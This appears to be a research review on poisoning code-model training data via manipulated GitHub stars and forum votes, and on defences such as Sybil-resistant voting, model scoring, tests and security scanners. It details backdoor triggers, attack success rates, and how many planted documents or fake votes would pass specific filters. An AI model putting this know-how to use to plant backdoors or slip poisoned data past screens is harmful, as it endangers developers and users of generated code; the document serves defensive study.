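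### Popular repositories and code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked programs that suggest how to finish a line of code as a developer types. They noted that builders of these programs usually chose their training code by GitHub stars, and that about 600 stars were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python. They added that one person could give stars from many accounts, and that websites sold them.

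In the experiment, the team built a training set from the 3,400 most-starred suitable repositories, keeping 2,800 for training, and then added the poisoned files directly. It didn't buy stars or check whether a promoted repository would have made the list. The argument about stars is a reasonable assumption, and the later fake-star campaigns on GitHub make it more so. Still, 600 stars is about three times the average number of suspected fake stars in those campaigns.

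The poisoned files encouraged three insecure choices: an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections, and too little processing of passwords before using them as keys. Each attack used at least 800 files. The table shows how often the insecure choice was the top suggestion of a program based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

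| Insecure choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 0% | 100% |
| Obsolete protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Too little password processing | 0.6% | 77.4% |

The program's accuracy on other code stayed the same. A second program, Microsoft's Pythia, was harder to influence. The obsolete protocol became its top suggestion in about 40% of cases, but the weak encryption mode never did. The team also tried to limit the attack to particular projects. The insecure choices then came first in 38% to 50% of cases in those projects, but also in 22% to 25% elsewhere.

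The 800 planted files were a small share of the whole training set, but they may well have outnumbered the honest examples of the same choice, because only 2% of the training repositories, or about 56, selected a mode for this encryption method. An attack on something that programmers do in every file would probably need many more planted files.

The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes similar attacks beyond autocompletion, on models that search code, find defects and repair them. The models in the early experiments were tiny by current standards.

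### Success rates on a larger model

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In their scenario, an attacker trains the finished model further on poisoned examples and publishes the result as safe and useful. The attacker doesn't need to post poisoned code, promote it or get it selected as training data. Votes and stars could matter only later, by persuading developers to download the model.

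The attack is a backdoor, meaning that the model misbehaves only when a certain feature, the trigger, is present. Here the trigger is the formatting style of the code that the developer has already written. The team tested five types of weakness, using one poisoned model for each. The table gives the percentage of completions that an automatic security checker flagged when the trigger was present:

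| Weakness | Original model, test scripts | Poisoned model, test scripts | Poisoned model, relevant real code | Poisoned model, random real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting input without proper checks | 1.9 | 94.9 | 90.9 | 46.8 |
| Giving access to files outside a permitted folder | 15.7 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 29.8 |
| Running system commands hidden in user input | 16.9 | 93.0 | 80.9 | 30.8 |
| Letting one visitor's script run in another's browser | 15.6 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 |
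| Letting user input rewrite a database query | 10.4 | 67.2 | 35.3 | 1.0 |

Without the trigger, the checker flagged 3% to 25% of the poisoned models' completions on the test scripts, compared with 2% to 29% of the original model's. The database weakness was the hardest to plant, which Tran and colleagues attribute to Qwen's safety training. The 1% rate on random real code may have a simpler explanation, that most of those scripts have no reason to query a database.

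The attack made the models somewhat less capable, which a careful buyer might notice. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, but the detailed results show average drops of about 6 points on HumanEval and 8 on MBPP. The model with the database weakness lost nearly 12 points on HumanEval.

The high success rates also depended on poisoning half of each training set, which had between 13,600 and 32,700 examples. No vote-filtered forum data would have such a high share of poisoned examples. The study shows that a fairly large code model can learn to write insecure code when triggered, but it doesn't show how little poison would be enough.

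### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the model. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison.

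Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

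The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished chatbots on data poisoned to make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the outcome, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Hillel and colleagues found something similar with votes. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time.

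Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is simple to learn. They didn't test insecure code, so their results don't show that 250 answers can make any model write it. Their models also hadn't gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The team states that it didn't demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

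When an attack has no special trigger, the proportion of planted answers should matter again, at least among answers on the same subject. The phrase that set off the gibberish presumably appeared nowhere in the clean text, so no amount of clean text could teach the model that the phrase was harmless. A certificate error, however, is an ordinary problem, and clean data contains plenty of answers that keep the certificate check on, each of which contradicts the planted answers.

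Preference data may also behave differently. Rando and Tramèr, as cited in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), tried to plant a backdoor that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. If that threshold applied to the 15 million pairs of forum answers used to train WorldPM, an attacker would need to control about 750,000 of them. An attack on one narrow kind of question might need far fewer, but nobody seems to have measured this for forum votes.

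### Clean data can make poison stronger

In some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data created a backdoor that the poisoned data couldn't create by itself.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that contained a particular user name. The lists contained no German but carried faint traces of the model that wrote them. The researchers then trained a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on the lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

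The effect also occurred with examples that people could understand. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user with that name that were answered with outdated bird names. Only 8.1% of the model's answers to this user on general subjects then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 modern bird names for other users, the share rose to 71.9%.

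The likely reason is that the poisoned examples have two things in common, the kind of task and the trigger. A model that sees only these examples can't tell which of the two explains the unusual behaviour, and tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for how strongly the behaviour appears:

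```text
L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )
```

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, from 0 for an unrelated kind to 1 for exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* describe how resistant the model is to change, and the team set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With 250 poisoned examples and the same 100,000 matching clean ones, *L* is 0.14.

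The experimental results matched the formula on the main points. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, and so did removing the names. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even when there were plenty of clean ones. However, the formula doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

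The team took small existing models and trained them further. None of the experiments involved insecure code or forum text, so they show that such an effect is possible, but not that it happens in code training. They cast doubt on the assumption that mixing suspicious data with enough good data makes it safe. They also complicate the screening of training data, because a batch that looks harmless when tested separately may not be harmless in the full mixture.

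### A strict filter that the attacker can pass

Suppose a developer has a million forum answers, including 250 from an attacker, and keeps the 100,000 with the highest scores. If the attacker's answers collect votes like any others, about 25 of them remain. That is well below the 100 documents that failed to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the filter stops the attack.

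If the attacker has enough votes to push all 250 documents past the threshold, the documents' share of the data rises from 0.025% to 0.25%. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the higher share should make little difference, because 250 documents may be enough either way. The filter's protection then depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get the votes.

The effort needed to get 250 poisoned documents past a filter varies a lot between the filters that developers have described. YuLan's minimum score of 4 would take 1,000 upvotes for 250 answers if nobody downvoted them. Tufano and colleagues' rule would let an answer in with a single accepted mark, so 250 marks would be enough. A star threshold applies to a whole repository, so a little over 100 stars could get any number of files past YuLan's star filter. Further filters would remove some of these files, especially near-copies, but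 stars still protect a dataset much less per document than votes on individual answers do.

A strict filter could make poisoning with ordinary insecure code, which has no trigger, more effective. Suppose 2,000 honest answers among the million deal with certificate errors, and the filter keeps 200 of them. If all 250 planted answers are also about certificate errors and pass the filter, they make up 56% of the training answers on that subject, compared with 11% without the filter. Their share rises because the filter removes honest answers, much as in the encryption example from *You Autocomplete Me*.

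The work by Clarke and colleagues suggests the opposite for backdoors that depend on matching clean data, since a strict filter removes some of that data. But by their formula, removing it would have little effect. With 5,000 poisoned examples, reducing the clean ones from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers *L* from 0.76 to 0.69.

These estimates are calculated from experiments with other kinds of data. They suggest that developers should judge a vote filter by how many planted documents could pass it and how those documents would be spread across subjects, rather than by their share of the whole dataset.

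### Malicious code from models in use

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025; not the Chen team that audited Java answers) had language models turn pages from known scam websites into ordinary programming requests. They gave the requests to four commercial models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with no web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address.

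The team then selected the 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code and tested them on seven models released in 2025. Rates of malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 40% of the requests, to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model. These rates are high because the team had picked the most troublesome requests. About a quarter of the requests mentioned a scam site's address or domain, which a model could have copied, but excluding those requests hardly changes the results.

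Chen, Saba and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated the training data. They inferred this from what the models wrote because they couldn't inspect the data. The conclusion is likely right for many of the addresses, but a model might also have made up a plausible address that a scammer happened to own. The study doesn't examine whether votes or stars helped any scam pages get into a training set.

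The study was prompted by a case in November 2024, when a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running a program from ChatGPT that sent his digital wallet's key to a scam site. The scammers had spread instructions for using their site on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other platforms. ChatGPT had apparently found the site through a live web search, since a screenshot of the conversation shows a list of sources, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. That would make this a failure of retrieval, even though it looks like a successful poisoning attack.

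### Has anyone shown the whole chain?

None of these studies follows an attack from manipulated votes to a changed production model. They cover the links as follows:

| Study | Posting | Promotion | Selection | Training | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Estimated | Not involved | Estimated | Not tested | Not tested |
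| Hillel and colleagues | Model writes the text | Simulated votes | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
| Schuster and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
| Tran and colleagues | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Tested | Tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Assumed | Not involved | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
| Clarke and colleagues | Assumed | Not involved | Assumed | Tested | Tested |
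| Chen, Saba and colleagues | Seen in one case | Not examined | Inferred | Inferred | Tested on commercial models |

Fake-star campaigns show that people can promote worthless repositories, and the training experiments show that models learn from poisoned data. The evidence is weakest for the step between the two, because no experiment in the table runs documents with manipulated scores through a real vote or star filter and then trains a model on the documents that pass.

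Researchers could study vote manipulation without touching a live website by adding insecure answers with invented votes to an old copy of Stack Overflow. They could then apply a published filter such as YuLan's, and train one model on the result and another on the same data without the planted answers. Varying the number of invented votes would show how much the votes add to the effect of the text itself.

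## Defences and other quality labels

The poisoning experiments suggest that a vote filter protects a dataset only as well as the website protects its votes. Developers can try to make votes harder to fake, replace them with another label, or use what people wrote as well as how they voted. But people also vote honestly for insecure code such as `verify=False`, so a remedy that works well against manipulation can still leave the dataset's code just as insecure.

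### Why equal votes can't withstand fake accounts

A star on GitHub counts the same whoever gives it. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation rule, meaning one that treats all accounts alike, can be proof against Sybil accounts. Under a symmetric rule, if two accounts swapped names, they would swap reputations too, and nothing else would change.

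An attacker with enough accounts could copy the whole community, with a fake account for every user and a fake vote for every real one. A symmetric rule gives the copy the same results as the original, so the fake version of the most respected user ranks as high as the real one. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), symmetric rules are vulnerable even if the attacker can add only one account.

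Stack Overflow's old minimum of 15 points for upvoting was also symmetric, because users could earn the points from anyone. Newcomers could reach the minimum by accepting each other's answers, without help from established users.

The theorem applies to rules based only on who supports whom. A site can avoid this limit by giving some accounts special status or by using other information, such as IP addresses. Even then, a vote score has a weakness because it is a sum across accounts. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rule can rank every fake account below its owner and still let the owner benefit, because many small reputations add up.

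### Counting votes along chains of trust

Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed SumUp, a system that limits votes from fake accounts. (This is not the Tran team that poisoned a code model.) SumUp starts from a trusted user, the vote collector. A vote counts only if it can reach the collector along links between users who know each other, and most links can carry just one vote. An attacker can open 10,000 accounts and link them to each other, but their votes still have to pass through the attacker's links with honest users, so an attacker with 100 such links can get about 100 votes through.

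Links close to the collector need more capacity so that they don't block honest votes, but this creates a weak point. In a simulated worst case, an attacker with a link right beside the collector cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector marked the first batch as bad, the attacker's capacity fell to 97.

In simulations on friend networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp kept more than 90% of honest votes as long as fewer than 1% of honest users voted on an item. The researchers also applied it to real votes on Digg, a news site, with the site's founder as the collector. It counted less than half of the votes for 800 articles that Digg had marked as popular. When the researchers read 30 of these, they found signs of an attack in 15. The most common sign was that many of the voters had registered on the day the article was submitted.

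SumUp relies on links between users that are hard to get. Stack Overflow has no network of friends, and following someone on GitHub takes one click, so neither site has an obvious set of such links. The company running a site could perhaps build one from years of ordinary collaboration, such as accepted pull requests. An outside dataset builder would find that difficult for GitHub stars and impossible for Stack Overflow votes, because the voters' identities are secret.

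### Votes that earn their weight

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe their 2007 algorithm, the influence limiter, which needs no friend network. They designed it for websites that predict how much a particular person will like a film or an article. Other users' ratings arrive one at a time, and each one shifts the prediction. When the person rates the item, the system checks whether each shift brought the prediction closer to that rating or further away.

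Accounts gain credit for improving predictions and lose it for making them worse. The system shrinks every new rating so that the harm it could do is no larger than the account's credit plus a small starting allowance. The site chooses two numbers, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand (*n*) and the total harm it will tolerate (*c*):

```text
starting allowance of each account  =  c / n
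most harm that n fake accounts can do, over all items  =  c
information lost from each honest account  =  at most a constant × log(n / c)
```

For example, suppose the largest possible error in a single prediction is 1, and the site tolerates a total harm of 1 from 1,000 fake accounts. Each account then starts with an allowance of 0.001, so its first vote has a thousandth of the normal weight. Together, the 1,000 accounts can do as much harm as one completely wrong prediction.

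An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny weight. If each of her votes would improve a prediction by 0.5 at full weight, her credit grows by half with each vote. Her first ten votes together count for about a ninth of one ordinary vote, and she reaches nearly full weight after 17. Protecting the site against 10,000 fake accounts would delay her by only about six votes, because the number of votes she needs grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts. But if each vote improves the prediction by just 0.05, she needs about 142 votes, and many people never cast that many.

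Newcomers face this kind of disadvantage on any site where new identities are easy to create. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Resnick and Sami also proved that a better algorithm can't remove the disadvantage, because at first nobody can tell a well-informed rater from someone guessing at random. In the worst case, any system with the same guarantee has to discard information on the order of log(*n*/*c*) from every honest rater, so no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. Stack Overflow took the opposite approach when it introduced free votes to welcome newcomers.

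The guarantee has two gaps that matter for code. It covers only the immediate effect of a vote, but planted upvotes also attract more upvotes from other people. It also limits only total harm and counts every item equally. An account could earn credit through many sensible votes on answers about sorting a list, then use it to promote a few harmful answers about certificates. By the algorithm's measure, the account has done almost no net harm, but a dataset builder might care far more about the certificate answers.

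The algorithm's results also depend on who supplies the final verdict. If the site uses the asker's report that the code worked, accounts that upvote `verify=False` will gain influence. To favour secure answers, the site would need people who understand security to judge some of them, and the algorithm would extend their judgments to the rest.

### Cleaning the counts

A dataset builder who can't change the voting rules can still remove suspicious votes before applying a filter. This is practical on GitHub because stars are public. StarScout, the detector that looks partly for groups of accounts starring the same repositories together, found 76% of the accounts in a known campaign. If it removed the same share of bought stars from every campaign, one that bought 205 would keep about 49. That is too few for YuLan's threshold of more than 100, which the buyer would need about 420 stars to pass,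 but enough for a threshold of 5 or 10.

Most of the campaign repositories were probably involved in some kind of abuse, so subtracting the stars may be too lenient. A builder could reasonably drop all of these repositories.

A simpler defence is for the builder to take one copy of the data now and another some months later, and keep only what is still online. In the fake-star study, this would have removed 90% of the campaign repositories and only 5% of the ordinary comparison group. The waiting time in that study varied from weeks to years, though, so a gap of three months might remove fewer repositories.

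For Stack Overflow, the dataset builder can use scores from a later copy of the site's data, after the site has had time to cancel votes. When the site penalised voting rings, it usually did so within two weeks, so waiting for the next quarterly copy should catch most of its corrections. Comparing the earlier and later copies wouldn't reveal rings that the site never detects. Nobody seems to have tested how much this method improves a dataset.

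Comparing copies does very little to improve security, because users so rarely repair insecure Java snippets that nearly all of them would look stable and trustworthy in both copies.

### Asking for several signals at once

Tufano and colleagues required projects to have minimum numbers of contributors and pull requests as well as meet their star threshold. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes a similar system for ranking scientists and papers. The system rates each account by its weakest signal, so extra points on one signal can't compensate for a low value on another.

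In simulations with artificial data, networks of fake accounts, groups of colluding users and floods of generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely. On GitHub, for example, a careful one-person library would fail Tufano's rule however good its code is.

Prost also shows mathematically that using the weakest signal doesn't help if some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs. The 88 malicious repositories with invented histories that Island described come close to meeting this condition.

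Another option is to deduct reputation from voters. According to Prost, Stack Overflow users lose one reputation point when they downvote an answer. They lose nothing for upvoting, although in the news-site experiment only planted upvotes had a lasting effect. The deduction may discourage revenge voting, but it also slightly penalises users who downvote insecure code to warn others, and not those who upvote it.

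### Letting a model score the files

Many developers now ask a language model to assess code directly. *Seed-Coder* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company ByteDance did this for a family of models with 8 billion parameters. ByteDance had another company's model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate 222,066 GitHub files from 0 to 10. It then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, because running the large one on all of GitHub would have been too slow. The team scored every file with the small model and dropped roughly the lowest 10%.

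The instructions to the large model cover four qualities:

- **Readability:** comments, sensible names and consistent formatting.
- **Modularity:** short functions, each with a clear purpose.
- **Clarity:** little repetition, and no large blocks of disabled code.
- **Reusability:** no syntax or logical errors, complete functionality and little data written into the code.

Files that are mostly settings or data, or that a program generated, get a zero. The instructions contain nothing about security. The advice against hard-coding data might catch a few passwords and keys, but a tidy, well-commented script with `verify=False` meets every requirement. The cutoff is also lenient, so the filter would generally remove insecure code only if it were ugly as well.

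On 1,178 test files, the small model's rating differed from the large model's by 0.91 points on average, or 1.37 if every rating level counts equally. The small model had trouble identifying files that should get a zero. These figures measure how closely the small model imitates the large one, not whether either can detect bugs, even though the paper includes a neat, documented function with logical errors as an example of what human reviewers easily overlook.

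For the ablation, the team plotted benchmark results during training with and without the model-based filter. It presents the curves as evidence that the filter works but gives no figures for the size of the gain. A comparison that dropped a random 10% of the files would have helped to show how much the scores themselves contributed.

When the team scored web pages, documentation and online shops got high scores for their orderly layout, while forums scored low "despite containing valuable content". The team then set different cutoffs for different kinds of page. A scorer that prefers tidy text could easily rate a polished but insecure answer above a careful but hastily written one.

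ByteDance also still used popularity to select data. To teach the model how developers change code, the team used 74 million commits (recorded changes) from about 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, ten forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The maintenance requirement should be a useful defence, because most repositories in the fake-star campaigns were active only briefly.

Votes on a file can't affect a model-based score, but an attacker can still influence the score by changing the file's text. Christiano (2016) notes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely partly on secrecy for protection. ByteDance published its full scoring instructions, which helps research but also lets an attacker learn in advance what kind of file will pass.

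### Tests, linters and security scanners

For some of its later training, the ByteDance team used tests to decide which answer was better. Its model wrote hundreds of answers to a programming task, and the team ran them against automatically generated tests and made preference pairs from the results. It trained on about 20,000 pairs from difficult tasks. This label is much closer to correctness than a forum score is, and votes can't change it. But both lines in the certificate example would fetch the data from an ordinary server, so a test would need to include a server with a false certificate to distinguish them.

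Static analysis examines code without running it. Linters, the most common tools for this, mainly report bad style and likely mistakes. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) compared a linter with model-based scoring and with rewriting the code. They continued training Llama-3.1-8B on about 50 billion tokens in each run, changing only the Python code, which came from the StarCoder 2 project. No version of the code was repeated during training, so this comparison avoids the repetition that complicated the SantaCoder result on stars.

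| Treatment of the Python code | Removed | Further gain on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop code that doesn't compile | 9.7% | Some improvement |
| Drop code with a linter score below 7 out of 10 | 34.3% | More than 1 point |
| Also drop code that a model rates below 6 out of 10 | Not stated in the comparison | Less than 1 point |
| Instead of the model's ratings, rewrite the code in a better style | – | About 7 to 9 points |
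| Then rewrite it again to be complete and efficient | – | About 5 to 6 points |

(The rewriting ranges include HumanEval+, a stricter version of the test.)

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 1-point gain means solving fewer than two more of them. Differences of that size between the filters could well be luck. The gains from rewriting are much larger, and rewriting took only 22% more computing power than having a model score everything, so the team dropped the scoring step.

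None of these results concern security. A model that rewrites a script in a better style may keep `verify=False` and add a comment above it. The same method would be a good way to test a security filter if HumanEval were replaced with a measure of insecure output.

A security scanner checks code for vulnerabilities directly, so it can find `verify=False` with a simple rule, regardless of the answer's votes. But short forum snippets are harder to scan than whole files because they often lack the surrounding code. In the repeated JavaScript audit, the checking program couldn't read 45% of the snippets. A filter would have to either drop nearly half of such a collection or let that code through unchecked.

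When a scanner can read the code, its false alarms may not matter much. About 85% of Cppcheck's warnings were real in the original C and C++ study. Dropping every snippet it flagged in that study would also remove about 1,760 harmless ones, or 0.3% of the collection. Even a tool as unreliable as Dicos, whose precision fell to 11% in the repeat audit, would remove only a small part of the data. Missed weaknesses are a more serious problem, and researchers rarely know how many there are.

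A scanner's misses are especially serious if someone has planted the code. A scanner that catches 90% of 2,500 planted documents leaves 250, which was enough for a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

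A scanner's findings can be used to delete code, but a flagged answer and its corrected version could also serve as a preference pair of the kind that Rosset and colleagues added to their training data.

### Using the comments

Comments carry more information than votes, but people don't always act on them. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which nearly a third of comments calling for a change never led to one. The paper presents AUTOCOMBAT, a browser tool that revises a Stack Overflow answer in line with its comments.

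To test the approach, the researchers chose 1,000 edited answers about Python, Java, C# and JavaScript and read the comments and edits by hand. They kept 790 answers in which someone had acted on a comment. They then had four language models find the comments that called for improvements and revise the original answers, and compared the results with what people had done.

DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted 77% to 83% of the comments correctly, depending on thread length. GPT-5 missed almost no requests for a change, but in the longest threads it also treated two thirds of the ordinary comments as requests. DeepSeek's revisions fully preserved the purpose of the human version in 88% of cases and lost it completely in eight of the 790. In a survey of 58 software practitioners, 84.5% said they would use or recommend the tool.

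These results are encouraging for keeping answers up to date. But the researchers measured similarity to a human edit and whether the purpose stayed the same, and did not run the code or check its security. If the human editor fixed a certificate error badly, a model that made the same fix would score well.

SOSecure, a 2025 system, repairs insecure code using a collection of Stack Overflow answers and comments that point out vulnerabilities. After a model has written a program, SOSecure searches the collection for discussions of similar code and prompts the model to consider revising the program in light of them. On three test sets, it fixed 72%, 91% and 97% of the insecure programs, compared with 49%, 57% and 38% for GPT-4 without the discussions.

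The improvement suggests that forums contain security knowledge that votes don't reflect. In the certificate example, one comment explaining that the line lets an attacker read the traffic could be enough for SOSecure to fix the code, even if the answer has 14 upvotes and the comment has none. However, SOSecure corrects code after the model has written it. Using the same discussions to clean training data seems a natural next step, but it would need its own test.

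### Can comments be gamed too?

Comments are in one way easier to manipulate than votes, because an attacker usually needs several accounts to change a score, but a single comment may be enough to change a revised answer. AUTOCOMBAT instructs the model to apply a requested change "even if a suggested change appears incorrect". If two comments conflict, the later one takes precedence. These rules suit a study of how faithfully models follow human feedback, but in a training pipeline they would give the last commenter control over the code.

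The test set can't show how serious this is, because Bappon and colleagues left out requests that nobody had acted on, to keep the comparison with human edits consistent. Those requests probably include most of the mistaken or malicious suggestions. Ordinary filters may not help, since the study of web comments in training data found that hostile comments passed filtering about as often as others.

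An important advantage of comments is that people or programs can check them. A downvote gives no reason, but a library's documentation will usually show whether a comment calling one of its functions obsolete is right. A dataset builder could therefore use comments only to decide which answers to examine more closely. A false warning would then waste some effort without changing the data, and one honest warning would be enough to prompt a check. This approach would still miss insecure code that nobody has criticised, including most copies of the trust-every-certificate snippet in the audit by Chen and colleagues.

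The table compares the remedies on the three aims. Where no study has measured an effect, the entry is a judgment based on how the method works.

| Remedy | Security | Correctness | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes along trusted links (SumUp) | No direct effect | No direct effect | Strong in simulations, if links are hard to get |
| Influence limiter | Only if security experts supply verdicts | Depends on the verdicts | Proven limit for a fixed number of accounts |
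| Removing suspected fake stars | No direct effect | Little effect | Good against large campaigns, poor at low thresholds |
| Comparing copies over time | Very little, because repairs are rare | Picks up some edits | Promising for GitHub, untested for votes |
| Requiring several signals | No direct effect | Unclear; excludes good small projects | Better than one signal, unless an attacker can fake them all |
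| Model-based scoring | Not part of Seed-Coder's instructions | Small gain over a linter | Immune to votes, but open to code written to please the scorer |
| Running tests | Only if the tests cover attacks | Strong | Strong if the developer controls the tests |
| Linter | Little | Small gain | Immune to votes, but easy to satisfy |
| Security scanner | Good for known weaknesses in readable code | Little | Catches obvious planted code, misses subtle cases |
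| Revising code from comments | Large gain with SOSecure | Plausible, but AUTOCOMBAT's study didn't run the code | Weak if the model obeys comments, better if it checks them |
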